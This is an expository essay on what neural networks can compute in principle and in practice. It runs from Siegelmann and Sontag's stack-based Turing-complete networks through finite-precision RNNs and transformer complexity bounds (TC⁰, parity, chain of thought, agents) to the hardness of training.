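They organised it as stacks. A stack is a pile where one can add an item at the top (push) or take one off the top (pop). If all the items are alike, only the height *s* matters, and one unit can store it as the binary fraction with *s* ones after the point:

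$$q_s = 0.\underbrace{11\ldots1}_{s} = 1 - 2^{-s}$$

Pushing replaces *q* with $q/2 + 1/2$, which shifts the digits one place to the right and puts a new 1 in front. Popping replaces it with $2q - 1$, which undoes this. The test for emptiness is $\sigma(2q)$. An empty stack has *q* = 0 and gives 0, and any other has *q* of at least 1/2 and gives 1. For a stack of three items:

$$
\begin{aligned}
q &= 0.111_2 = \tfrac{7}{8} \\
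\text{push:} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{7}{8} + \tfrac{1}{2} &= \tfrac{15}{16} = 0.1111_2 \\
\text{pop:} \quad 2\cdot\tfrac{7}{8} - 1 &= \tfrac{3}{4} = 0.11_2 \\
\text{test:} \quad \sigma\big(2\cdot\tfrac{7}{8}\big) &= \sigma(1.75) = 1
\end{aligned}
$$

The harder part is to make these operations conditional. The control must be able to pop a stack in some states and leave it alone in others. The obvious way is to multiply by a control signal *c* that is 1 or 0, and Jordan Pollack had already built a universal network with units that multiply. People working on the question mostly thought that multiplication was necessary. Siegelmann and Sontag did without it:

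$$q \leftarrow \sigma\big(\sigma(q) + \sigma(q + c - 1) - \sigma(c)\big)$$

If *c* = 0, the middle term is σ(*q* − 1), which is 0, and *q* doesn't change. If *c* = 1, the sum is *q* + *q* − 1, which is a pop. The three inner σs are units that update on one tick, and the outer σ is a unit that updates on the next. A conditional push can work the same way, with $q + \tfrac12\sigma(c - q)$. They could build the finite control from logic gates, which are enough to look up a rule in a finite table. Researchers had known how to make logic gates out of threshold units since the work of Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts in the 1940s.

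Stacks can replace a tape because the tape's contents can be stored as two numbers, and a stack can hold a number as its height. Suppose each cell holds a 0 or a 1, with 0 for a blank, and the tape is cut at the machine's head. The cells on the left form a binary number whose last digit is the cell nearest the head, and so do the cells on the right. Moving the head one cell takes the last digit off one number and attaches it to the other. Taking off a digit is halving with a remainder, and attaching one is doubling and adding the digit. A stack's number can be doubled by popping its items one at a time and pushing two onto a spare stack for each, until the first stack is empty. If the left side of the tape reads 101, which is 5, attaching a 1 turns five items into ten and then eleven, which is 1011 in binary. Three stacks are therefore enough, one for each side of the tape and one spare.

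Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can run any program if their input includes a description of it. A network that imitates a universal machine can therefore run every program without any change to its weights. By a rough count, Siegelmann and Sontag needed fewer than 100,000 units for this. Their stacks of identical items are very slow, however. Forty cells of tape can stand for a number around a trillion, so moving the head once can take about a trillion pushes and pops.

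They soon improved on both counts. The faster construction encodes stacks of bits as numbers, for instance by writing each 0 as the base-4 digit 1 and each 1 as the base-4 digit 3, so that the numbers for different stacks stay well apart. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets*, gave a universal network of about 1,000 units whose running time is proportional to the Turing machine's. The 1995 journal version gave a network of 886 units that simulates the machine in real time, with no slowdown.

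The theorem also implies that no procedure can decide for every such network whether a given unit will ever reach the value 1, because no procedure can decide for every program whether it will ever stop.

None of this involves learning. Siegelmann and Sontag worked out every weight by hand. They wanted to find the ultimate limits of networks while "ignoring issues of training and practicality of implementation".

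### When numbers have finitely many bits

A stack of *s* items takes up *s* binary digits of a single number. The reader's objection to Shah applies here, because a fixed number of bits limits the height of the stacks.

The usual 32-bit format keeps 24 significant binary digits. The first 24 pushes work, but the 25th rounds *q* up to exactly 1. A pop then gives 2·1 − 1 = 1, so the stack can never become empty again. If one side of the tape must be encoded as a number no greater than 24, it can be only four cells long. Stacks of bits do only slightly better. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, estimated that a 32-bit number has room for about 15 pushes.

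With finite precision and no outside memory, a recurrent network is a finite-state machine. The one with 886 units has 886 × 32 = 28,352 bits, and so at most $2^{28{,}352}$ states. Even with that many states, it cannot do some simple tasks, such as checking whether a string of *a*s followed by *b*s, of any length, has equally many of each. Because there are only finitely many states, two different numbers of *a*s, *i* and *j*, must leave the network in the same state. If *i* *b*s follow, it gives the same answer in both cases, but it should accept only the string with *i* *a*s.

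Siegelmann and Sontag's later paper, *Analog Computation Via Neural Networks*, shows that a network's power depends heavily on the precision of its weights. The paper allows weights to be any real numbers, including ones with endless digits that follow no rule. Given exponential time, such networks can recognise every set of strings, even those that no Turing machine can recognise. One irrational weight is enough, because its digits can store a circuit for every length of input. Nobody takes this to mean that a neural network running on a real computer is more powerful than the computer.

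Weiss and colleagues studied what finite precision does to the recurrent networks that people were actually using for language at the time. They assumed that the network reads one symbol per step and has to answer when the input ends. Two designs dominated: the LSTM (long short-term memory), which dates from 1997, and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), from 2014. Many people regarded them as nearly interchangeable, but they update their memory differently:

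$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{LSTM:} \quad c_t &= f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, \tilde c_t \\
\text{GRU:} \quad h_t &= z_t\, h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t)\, \tilde h_t
\end{aligned}
$$

The network uses its input and previous state to compute $f_t$, $i_t$ and $z_t$, which lie between 0 and 1, and the proposals $\tilde c_t$ and $\tilde h_t$, which lie between −1 and 1. An LSTM can set both $f_t$ and $i_t$ to 1. Its memory then becomes the old value plus the proposal, so it can count up and down with proposals of +1 and −1. A GRU always takes a weighted average of the old value and the proposal, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. All its counts must fit in that interval, and finite precision limits how many different counts it can represent. Simple recurrent networks whose units squash their values have the same problem. Those whose units only set negative values to 0 can count, but are notoriously hard to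 train.

An LSTM's counter is also finite. In the 32-bit format, adding 1 stops having any effect at 16,777,216. That limit is still far higher than 24, because the LSTM uses the same 24 digits to write the count as an ordinary binary number.

To see whether training finds these counters, Weiss and colleagues trained small one-layer networks to recognise strings of *n* *a*s followed by *n* *b*s, for *n* up to 100. The LSTM was reliable up to *n* = 256, and plots of its memory showed particular numbers rising steadily and then falling. The GRU accepted strings with one *b* too many from *n* = 39 onwards, well within the training range. On a thousand test strings, the LSTM got 100% right and the GRU 87.0%. In a harder version with equal numbers of *a*s, *b*s and *c*s, the LSTM scored 98.6% and the GRU 86.9%.

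The LSTM's counter was slightly off because training had not pushed its gates all the way to 1. It might add 0.99 for each *a* and subtract 0.98 for each *b*, and over hundreds of symbols the difference adds up. Even with exact counters, a machine that has only counters and reads one symbol per step cannot recognise palindromes, because it would need to remember the order of the symbols.

Transformers have since replaced LSTMs and GRUs in most language work, so this comparison is mainly of historical interest. But it shows that two architectures that are both Turing-complete in theory can differ on a very simple task when their numbers have finite precision.

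### What is left of Shah's argument

The standard reply to the finite-precision objection is that physical computers are finite too, so if the objection shows that neural networks cannot really compute, it also applies to laptops. A laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory is, strictly speaking, a finite-state machine with about 130 billion bits. People still call it a general-purpose computer because the same program could handle longer inputs if someone added memory. Siegelmann and Sontag's network can likewise handle longer inputs with the same weights, needing only more digits in the values of its units.

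In practice, though, the network stores memory differently from a laptop. A laptop keeps each bit in its own place, so doubling the memory means doubling the parts. In the network, the bottom item of a stack of a thousand sits in the thousandth binary digit of one number, and every pop doubles any error in that number. Software can store numbers that long, but engineers have been moving toward lower precision. In 2018, Weiss and colleagues already pointed to networks that did well with 4-bit weights. The construction proves what is possible in principle, but it is a poor model of how any useful network works.

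For tasks of limited size, Shah's conclusion doesn't require unlimited precision. In *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning*, Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart (2025) proved that a feedforward network can reproduce any circuit exactly on a digital computer, with overflow included. They apply this to a Turing machine that stops after *T* steps, and the resulting network's size grows roughly with the square of *T*. This is because the machine can reach only about *T* cells in *T* steps, so a grid with one block of units for each cell at each step is enough. They conclude that no reasoning task is beyond neural networks, but they assume perfect training and a network as large as the task requires.

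So if a computer program can do a task on inputs up to a given length and within a given time, some finite-precision network can do it too. Anyone who says that no neural network could represent causal reasoning, rules, or human prior knowledge would have to argue that no computer program could either. That is a respectable position in philosophy, but it is a claim about computers in general.

To compute anything a computer can on inputs of every length, a single network with fixed precision needs memory outside itself. It can act as the finite control of a Turing machine if a program around it supplies the tape, much as a person can multiply very long numbers with enough paper. The resulting system is as general as any computer with that much memory. Whether a transformer can use its own written output as the tape depends on details of its architecture.

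## What can a transformer not compute, and does writing out steps help?

A transformer has no loop within a single forward pass, so it can loop only by writing tokens and reading them back. What it can compute therefore depends on how much it can do in one pass and on what happens to the tokens it writes.

### A fixed number of stages

Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, has 28 layers. A 17-token question and a 17,000-token document both pass through all 28. The document takes far more arithmetic, but a layer can compute the output at one position without first computing the output at any other, so a graphics chip can do most of the work in parallel. Only the layers have to run one after another, and a longer input doesn't add layers.

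William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal turned this observation into a theorem in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023). They considered transformers with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision, meaning that each number has at most a constant times log *n* bits on an input of *n* tokens. They proved that every yes-or-no problem such a transformer can solve belongs to the complexity class TC⁰.

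TC⁰ is the class of problems that very shallow circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority gates can solve. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. A gate can have any number of inputs. Each input length *n* has its own circuit. As *n* grows, the number of gates may grow like a fixed power of *n*, but the depth (the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output) must stay the same.

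The proof replaces each layer with such a circuit. A layer multiplies numbers, adds as many as *n* of them, takes exponentials and divides. Circuits of constant depth can do all of this on numbers with about log *n* bits. If one layer needs depth *c*, then *L* layers need depth *cL*, which does not depend on *n*.

TC⁰ still includes adding, multiplying and dividing whole numbers of any length, as well as sorting. It also includes parity, because the parity network with *n* hidden threshold units is a shallow circuit of this kind. A task that a forward pass cannot do must involve a long chain of steps that cannot be shortened.

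### Following five cups

The task is to read a long list of moves that shuffle a row of five cups, A to E, and give the cups' final order. The only two moves are *s*, which swaps the first two cups, and *r*, which takes the first cup to the end of the row. The moves *s*, *r*, *s* turn ABCDE into BACDE, then ACDEB, then CADEB. The same moves in the order *r*, *s*, *s* end at BCDEA.

A recurrent network can do this with 120 states, one for each possible order, by updating its state after every move. A forward pass needs a shortcut once the list has more moves than the network has layers. One shortcut is to combine moves in pairs, since any two shuffles in a row are equivalent to one of just 120 possible shuffles. The first round turns 1,000 moves into 500 shuffles, the second leaves 250, and ten rounds leave one. A million moves take 20 rounds. The number of rounds still grows with the length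 of the list, though much more slowly.

David Barrington proved in the 1980s that tracking five cups as they are shuffled is as hard as any problem in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth that grows like log *n*. His proof uses shuffles to compute logical operations. For two shuffles *a* and *b*, the sequence is *a*, then *b*, then undo *a*, then undo *b*. If *a* and its undoing are left out, *b* and its undoing cancel, and vice versa. If both shuffles are present, the cups end up in a new order, so the sequence computes AND. With five cups, one can choose *a* and *b* so that the result can serve as *a* or *b* in a larger sequence of the same form, and so on to any depth. With four cups, sequences nested this way always return the cups to their original order after a few levels, and TC⁰ circuits can follow the shuffles.

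So if a transformer with a fixed number of layers could follow five cups through lists of every length in one pass, TC⁰ would contain all of NC¹. Most complexity theorists believe it doesn't, but this conjecture, written TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, is unproved. Most statements about what a transformer cannot do in one pass depend on it or on a similar conjecture. For example, if some problems with fast algorithms need more than logarithmic memory, as Merrill and Sabharwal assumed, then no such transformer can check in one pass whether a string fits an arbitrary context-free grammar included in the input.

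Nobody is close to proving that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), strong lower bounds are missing even for threshold circuits of depth three. Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT say that an OpenAI model's proof from November 2026 shows that any Boolean circuit that detects duplicates in a list of *n* items needs at least $n(\log n)^a$ gates for some positive constant *a*. Earlier bounds for comparable problems were only linear, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. But TC⁰ circuits can have $n^2$ or $n^{10}$ gates, so this bound doesn't separate TC⁰ from NC¹.

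Wide acceptance also does not guarantee that a conjecture in this field is true. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their AI models had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which says that computers can solve some problems only by trying nearly every possible answer. The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* reports that hundreds of studies had relied on the hypothesis, although Williams, a leading researcher in the area, had long doubted it in public. Disproving it would not settle TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, which is a separate conjecture.

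Even if the conjecture is true, it applies only to a fixed network and lists of unlimited length. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) gives a construction for any task that, like this one, needs only finitely many states. It handles inputs up to a chosen length *n*, with a number of layers that grows with log *n*. At one round of pairing per layer, 28 layers would be enough for 268 million moves. The bound therefore gives no reason to think that current models have too few layers for a list of a thousand moves.

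### Can a transformer compute parity?

Parity is in TC⁰, but Michael Hahn's *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2020) could have left many readers at the time thinking that transformers can't compute it. The first of its two results is a proof that transformers with hard attention, in which each position looks only at the position with the highest score, cannot compute parity on long inputs.

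The second is about soft attention, the kind real transformers use, which takes a weighted average over all positions. If the attention scores are bounded, each of *n* tokens has a weight of roughly 1/*n*. Hahn proved that changing one bit therefore changes the final output by at most a constant divided by *n*. In parity, changing any single bit reverses the correct answer. As the string gets longer, the outputs for "odd" and "even" get closer together, and the probability the network assigns to either answer approaches 50%.

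A network that gives the right answer with 50.01% confidence is still right, though. David Chiang and Peter Cholak used this fact in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022), which gives the weights of a two-layer transformer that computes parity for strings of every length. For the string 1011, with a start token at position 0, the first layer averages the bits over all five positions and gets 3/5. Each position also carries its own number divided by five, so position 3 carries 3/5 and is marked as the match. The second layer checks whether the marked position is odd or even. Position 3 is odd, so the string has an odd number of 1s.

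The mark gets fainter as the string gets longer, as Hahn's result requires. Chiang and Cholak got around that too, with layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales a network's internal numbers to a common size. It can magnify the faint signal until the network is as confident as one likes. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, have since worked out the exact rate of fading for transformers without this component. With *L* layers, changing one token before the last moves the output by at most

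$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n}$$

where *C* depends on the network but not on the input. They also built transformers that reach this rate, so nobody can improve the bound by more than a constant factor.

Weights that compute parity exist, but transformers are known to be bad at learning them from examples. Hahn and Mark Rofin explained why in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024). The sensitivity of a function is the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped. For parity, that is all *n* bits. They proved that a transformer that computes a highly sensitive function on long inputs sits at an isolated point in the space of possible weights, where a slight change to the weights ruins the output. The solution becomes more fragile as the input gets longer. Training moves through that space in small, noisy steps and tends to settle in broad regions where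 nearby weights work about equally well, which favours functions with low sensitivity.

The 2022 construction also needs numbers that become more precise as *n* grows, because it has to distinguish 3/5 from 4/5 and, at larger *n*, 300/501 from 301/501. Zhiyuan Li, Hong Liu and colleagues proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) that fixed-depth transformers with a constant number of bits of precision can solve only problems in AC⁰, which is TC⁰ without majority gates. Researchers proved in the 1980s that AC⁰ does not contain parity, so these transformers cannot compute it, and this limit does not depend on any conjecture.

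Whether a transformer can compute parity thus has different answers for hard attention, soft attention with growing precision, soft attention with constant precision, and trained networks. These answers all concern a single forward pass.

### What written steps add

Since each token takes its own forward pass, a transformer that writes 1,000 tokens runs up to 1,000 passes in sequence. In the task with five cups, it can write the new order after each move. Each step then depends only on the previous order and the next move. There are 120 × 2 = 240 combinations, few enough for a small network to store as a table. Parity also becomes easy, because each step depends on only two bits, the parity so far and the next input bit.

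*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2024) shows how much computational power a transformer gains from writing out a given number of steps. The table lists the results for fixed-depth transformers with log precision.

| Written steps on an input of length *n* | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
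| About *n* | Every task that needs finitely many states, such as following cups, and some harder ones |
| Any fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The second row reflects later work, which *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) uses in its proofs. A short chain adds so little because a wide circuit can try every possible chain. With a vocabulary of two symbols and an input of 1,000 tokens, a chain of ten steps can take only 1,024 forms. A circuit can check all of them at once and keep the one in which every token is what the transformer would have written.

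For the longer chains, Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer that simulates a Turing machine. Each token records one step of the machine, including its new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The transformer doesn't store the tape itself, so it uses attention to find the last step that wrote to the current cell. A computation of *t* steps takes about *t* tokens, plus a number proportional to the input length.

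Li and colleagues used circuits instead. If a circuit with *T* gates solves a problem, a transformer can solve it with about *T* written steps. Each step gives the value of one gate, which the transformer computes by looking up the values of the gate's inputs among the tokens it has already written. This construction needs only constant precision. No transformer with constant precision can compute parity in one pass, but a circuit with about *n* gates can compute it, so written steps provably help at this precision. With log precision, the gain depends on conjectures, because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems with polynomial-time algorithms.

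Li and colleagues also ran experiments on tasks that included shuffles of five objects, repeated squaring with remainders, and finding the output of a logic circuit. They trained some transformers to write the intermediate results and others to give only the final answer. To test whether the first group benefited only from the extra information during training, they trained a third group with the intermediate results as extra targets, but without letting the network read its own results back. Written steps made the networks much more accurate on these three tasks, especially networks with few layers, and the extra targets alone did not have the same effect. On the shuffles, shallow networks without written steps did little better than guessing.

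The theory also depends on the model reading back what it writes. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) mentions a 2024 experiment in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. Dots give the network more positions to compute with, but their content is known in advance, so the network can process them all in one pass, which makes the computation wider but no deeper. A fixed-depth transformer with log precision is still limited to TC⁰ with any number of dots up to a fixed power of *n*.

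### One transformer or a family of them

Many papers go slightly further than these theorems and claim that transformers are Turing-complete. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that most of the proofs use a different transformer for each input length, while Turing completeness requires one machine that handles every length. A deployed model has fixed weights, fixed numerical precision, and a fixed context window, which is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. In most of the proofs, the window or the precision grows with the input, much as TC⁰ uses a different circuit for each length.

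The objection applies more strongly to some constructions than to others. According to Brösamle and Eckstein's comparison, the number of weights in Merrill and Sabharwal's construction stays constant, and only the window and the precision grow. That resembles a laptop with more memory, or Siegelmann and Sontag's network with its ever longer fractions. In the construction by Li and colleagues, the number of weights grows slightly faster than the computation the network has to carry out, because the network has to store the circuit's wiring.

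Cui and colleagues study what one fixed transformer can do when the text is longer than its context window. Something outside the network, which they call the context manager, then has to select the tokens the transformer receives next. They show that the context manager's design matters more than the transformer's.

When the context window is nearly full, many coding assistants condense the text so far into a short summary and continue from there. Cui and colleagues proved that such a system has only constant memory, however long the input. It can't check whether the second half of a very long string is the first half reversed, because when it reaches the second half, it has only a summary of limited length of the first. Two different first halves must then share a summary, just as two different counts must share a state in a finite-precision recurrent network. For the same reason, it can't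 check a sum of two binary numbers of unlimited length.

Suppose instead that the program fills the window from the front of the text, adds the model's new token at the back, and deletes the front token. The text never gets longer than the input, so the memory is linear in the input's length. Cui and colleagues proved that the system can use all of this memory, even with a window of two tokens. Such a system can check reversed strings of any length, although it may have to cycle through the whole text to change one symbol.

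The text must be able to grow for the system to have the full power of a Turing machine. Dale Schuurmans and colleagues showed in 2024 that letting each step add two tokens while deleting one is enough. A memory that the model can read and write has the same effect. Cui and colleagues point out that the system is also trivially Turing-complete if the manager can run Python programs, whatever the transformer does. To learn anything about the transformer, they therefore allow the manager only simple operations such as adding, deleting and shifting tokens.

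"Constant memory" can still be large. A window of a million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 holds about 17 million bits, and the proof is about strings that are long even compared with that.

Within such limits, summaries can reduce the amount of context a model needs. Brösamle and Eckstein compared a plain chain of thought with one in which the model occasionally stops, writes a summary, and continues from the summary alone. Both can simulate a Turing machine, but the plain chain has to keep a record of every step in context, while the version with summaries only has to keep about as much as the machine's tape holds. A long computation may reuse a short tape many times. This is consistent with the result of Cui and colleagues, because Brösamle and Eckstein let the context window and the network grow with the amount of tape.

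They also addressed the complaint about precision. Earlier constructions could fail at small context lengths even with 32-bit numbers. Their construction instead lets depth and width grow with the logarithm of the context length, which is closer to how companies enlarge their models. It still works when numbers are rounded to the common 16-bit format, for contexts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens.

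To test which theory better predicts what networks learn, Brösamle and Eckstein trained small transformers to solve Sudokus by imitating a search algorithm that guesses and backtracks. With summaries, small models reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that wrote one long chain failed beyond a certain length. Moving from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, which is evidence that precision was not the bottleneck. Making the model larger helped, as their construction suggested. The experiment covers only one puzzle and one algorithm, and they point out that transformers can be hard to train even on tasks they can represent.

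### What an agent adds

An agent is a system in which a program repeatedly calls a language model, stores the results and uses the model's output to choose the next step. Qiao and colleagues proved that a single transformer and an agent differ in what they can compute. Their single transformer can write a chain of thought of any length and read all of it, but its numbers have fixed precision, so it cannot do arithmetic on expressions of every length. As an input repeats the same piece of text more times, the codes for positions eventually start to recur and the attention weights round to zero. At some point the network can no longer distinguish between different numbers of repetitions, even though the right answer depends on that number.

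Their agent has one transformer that decides whether to continue, another that carries out a step, a memory, and a few simple tools for reading and writing it. For every Turing machine, some agent of this kind does the same computation, using one cycle for each step of the machine. The precision its transformers need depends on the size of the machine's rule table, not on the length of the input or the running time. The tools are the same for every machine. A single transformer can do both jobs, given a suitable prompt.

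Qiao and colleagues then tested three language models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. Each model attempted them both in one response, optionally with written reasoning, and as an agent that repeatedly picked one operation and computed it, after which a program wrote the result back into the expression. At 30 operators, the agent's accuracy was higher by 23 percentage points with Llama3.1-8B, 18 with Qwen3-8B and 35 with GLM4.5-air. On short expressions, the agent was sometimes no better or worse, because every extra call is another chance to make a mistake. Over all lengths, GLM4.5-air got 72.92% right in one response and 83.38% as an agent.

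An expression with 30 operators is far too short for the theorem about precision to matter. The models that made these errors could have represented the right computation but didn't carry it out. The experiment supports the advice to break long tasks into small calls, but it is not evidence for the theorem.

Gai and colleagues asked whether a model can take over what the surrounding program does. In their theoretical example, the task is to decide whether one can drive from *s* to *t* on a map of one-way streets. The model only has to say whether a street leads directly from one junction to another, which is a simple lookup. The program keeps a list of the junctions it has reached and explores from there. Together they solve the problem for maps of any size, though most of the ability clearly comes from the program. If another widely believed conjecture is true, no transformer of fixed depth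 and polynomial size can solve the problem in one pass, or even with about log *n* written steps.

Gai and colleagues trained "student" models on records of a model working inside such a program. Two-layer students of the same size as the original did not catch up on nested brackets or on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, however the researchers changed the training data, but larger students did. With Qwen3-1.7B on competition mathematics, a program that made 85 calls to the model reached 43.6%, while a student that answered in one go levelled off near 36%. A student with 4 billion weights instead of 1.7 billion closed the gap. The deficit therefore depended on the network's size and was not a permanent feature of transformers.

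### Are agents limited to simple tasks?

Sikka and Sikka (2025) argue in *Hallucination Stations* that language models and agents cannot carry out tasks beyond a fairly low complexity. Their argument starts from the amount of arithmetic a model does. For an input of *N* tokens, each represented by *d* numbers, a transformer does roughly $N^2 d$ operations, whatever the input means. They measured 109,243,372,873 operations for Llama-3.2-3B on any input of 17 tokens, whether it was a request to explain renewable energy or a small algebra problem.

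Their second premise is that nothing can correctly complete a task in fewer steps than the task needs. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, shows that computers can solve more problems when given more time, so some problems need more than $N^2 d$ operations. Sikka and Sikka conclude that if a prompt contains a task of complexity $n^3$ or higher, where *n* is smaller than *N*, a language model "will unavoidably hallucinate". They extend this to agents because agents use language models. They add that one agent can't reliably check another's work on such a task, because checking would be at least as hard.

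The argument about time is sound for a model that has to answer with a single token. But $N^2 d$ is the amount of computation in one forward pass, and an answer of a thousand tokens takes a thousand passes. One of the paper's examples is to list all strings of length *k* over a given set of tokens. With two tokens and *k* = 10, there are 1,024 strings, and a model that writes them all out does more than 1,024 passes, so its total computation grows with the task.

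An operation count also doesn't measure the more serious limit on a single pass, which is how many steps it can do in sequence. Following a list of *n* moves with five cups takes about *n* table lookups, far fewer than $N^2 d$. A fixed-depth transformer still can't do this for long lists if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, because the lookups have to happen in sequence.

Another of their examples, matrix multiplication, fails by their own count of operations. The schoolbook method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices takes about $n^3$ operations. But the matrices have $2n^2$ entries, so a prompt that contains them has a length $N$ of at least $2n^2$ tokens, and $N^2$ is at least $4n^4$. A single pass therefore does more than $n^3$ operations. The task also doesn't require $n^3$ operations. Fakti.bg reports that the November 2026 OpenAI paper containing the circuit bound gives the exponent as exactly 9/4.

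The claim about checking isn't true in general either. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check whether *AB* = *C* for three *n* × *n* matrices. His method picks a random column *x* of 0s and 1s and compares *A*(*Bx*) with *Cx*. This takes about $3n^2$ multiplications, and a wrong *C* passes at most half the time. After 20 independent rounds, the chance of missing an error is below one in a million.

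Sikka and Sikka doubted that reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, escape the limit. One of their two reasons is that each step still has the same complexity as before. That is true, but many simple steps can add up to a hard computation, as they do in any computer, and Merrill and Sabharwal had already proved this for transformers. A theorem by Qiao and colleagues, though not written as a reply, directly contradicts the Sikkas' extension of the limit to agents.

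The Sikkas' other reason is that models cannot write enough tokens for many complex tasks, and they cite Apple's experiments with puzzles. This is a fair point, since a model limited to a million tokens cannot complete a task that takes a billion steps unless it finds a shortcut. It is harder to predict how many tokens a model needs. *LLM Complexity* (2026), which compares five models on twelve algorithmic tasks, finds that worst-case running time alone does not explain how many tokens they use.

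The Sikkas' position is milder than their theorem. They grant in their paper that several language models working together can do more than a single model can. Vishal Sikka told *Wired*, as quoted by Futurism, that "you can build components around LLMs that overcome those limitations". So his claim about a "pure LLM" is compatible with agents that do the tasks in question.

Their example of checking a travelling salesman's route shows how much such a component can matter. They estimate that confirming the shortest tour of 20 cities means comparing about $10^{17}$ routes, assuming the checker uses no clever method. The standard exact method takes about $20^2 \times 2^{20}$ operations, or 420 million. A model that wrote one token per operation would fill a million-token window 420 times. A model that can write and run a short program needs a few hundred tokens, and a laptop can run the program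 in seconds or minutes.

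## Why does training miss solutions that a network could represent?

Suitable weights exist for almost any computation of limited size, but training has to find them. Peri, Febbe and Fanelli (2026), in *Spectral Higher-Order Neural Networks Have Sharp Expressivity Bounds*, proved that a network with one hidden layer of *N* ReLU units (which turn negative totals into zero) can compute the parity of *N* bits. They then trained networks with 10 and 16 hidden units on strings of up to 17 bits. The training data contained every possible string, so the networks were never tested on a new one. The trained networks still fell short of the string lengths that the proof shows are possible. Adding hidden units helped, even though the smaller networks already had enough units for the task.

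Gradient descent is a local search, like walking down a mountain in thick fog. The walker can get stuck in a hollow that is not the lowest point, or on ground so flat that its slope gives no useful direction. A proof that good weights exist does not guarantee a downhill path to them. Trying every setting is infeasible, since even a hundred weights with ten possible values each have $10^{100}$ settings.

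### Three units can already be hard to train

A better search method would not always help. Blum and Rivest (1988), in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network Is NP-Complete*, studied a network with two hidden threshold units and one output unit, the same size as the XOR network described earlier. They proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any weights and thresholds make this network give the correct answer for every input in a given list. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem can be checked quickly, but a method that solved every case quickly would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which nobody knows one. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists.

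Finding suitable weights is easy for a single threshold unit. Rosenblatt's rule finds them if they exist, and standard methods can quickly check whether they do. Finding weights becomes difficult when the network has a hidden layer.

*The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) notes that Blum and Rivest's theorem is about the worst case. It implies that some lists are hard, but those lists may look nothing like the data people train on. The theorem also requires a perfect score from exactly three units. Hornik and colleagues showed that a network with *n* hidden units can reproduce any *n* answers as a lookup table, so the question becomes trivial with enough units, although such a table may be useless on new inputs.

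Later hardness results have similar conditions. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021) shows that training is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which is probably harder than any NP-complete problem. But the proof uses a specially chosen architecture, and practitioners may not need the exact optimum. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) shows that finding the smallest adequate number of hidden units is NP-hard for these networks, even when the input is a single number.

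Blum and Rivest concluded that, in practice, one should look for a network and an input encoding that suit the problem. Finding out whether training also fails on ordinary cases requires studying a particular task and training method.

### A gradient that hardly depends on the answer

*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) studies a version of parity that depends on a secret, randomly chosen subset of the *d* positions in a string. The label $h(x)$ is 1 if the string *x* has an even number of 1s in those positions, and −1 if it has an odd number. The learner sees random strings with their labels and must predict the labels of new strings. There are $2^d$ possible targets, one for each subset.

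Any two of these targets agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated. Let $p_w(x)$ be the network's output and let the loss be half the squared error. If E stands for the average over all strings, the gradient for target *h* is

$$\nabla F_h(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[p_w(x)\,\nabla p_w(x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[h(x)\,\nabla p_w(x)\big]$$

Only the last term depends on the target. It is the correlation between *h* and $\nabla p_w$, which describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. No function can correlate strongly with many targets that are uncorrelated with one another. Its squared correlations with all of them add up to at most its own average square, much as the squared coordinates of an arrow add up to its squared length. An average target therefore gets at most a $1/2^d$ share. This gives the bound

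$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathcal{H}, F, w) \le \frac{G(w)^2}{|\mathcal{H}|} = \frac{G(w)^2}{2^d}$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of targets, Var is the average squared distance between the gradient for one target and the mean gradient over all targets, and $G(w)^2$ is an upper limit on the average squared length of $\nabla p_w$.

For 50 bits, the square root of $2^{50}$ is about 34 million, so the gradient for one target typically differs from the mean by at most *G* divided by 34 million. The rounding error in a 32-bit number the size of *G* can be about twice as large, at *G* divided by 17 million. So at any given setting of the weights, training would take practically the same step whichever subset was the secret one.

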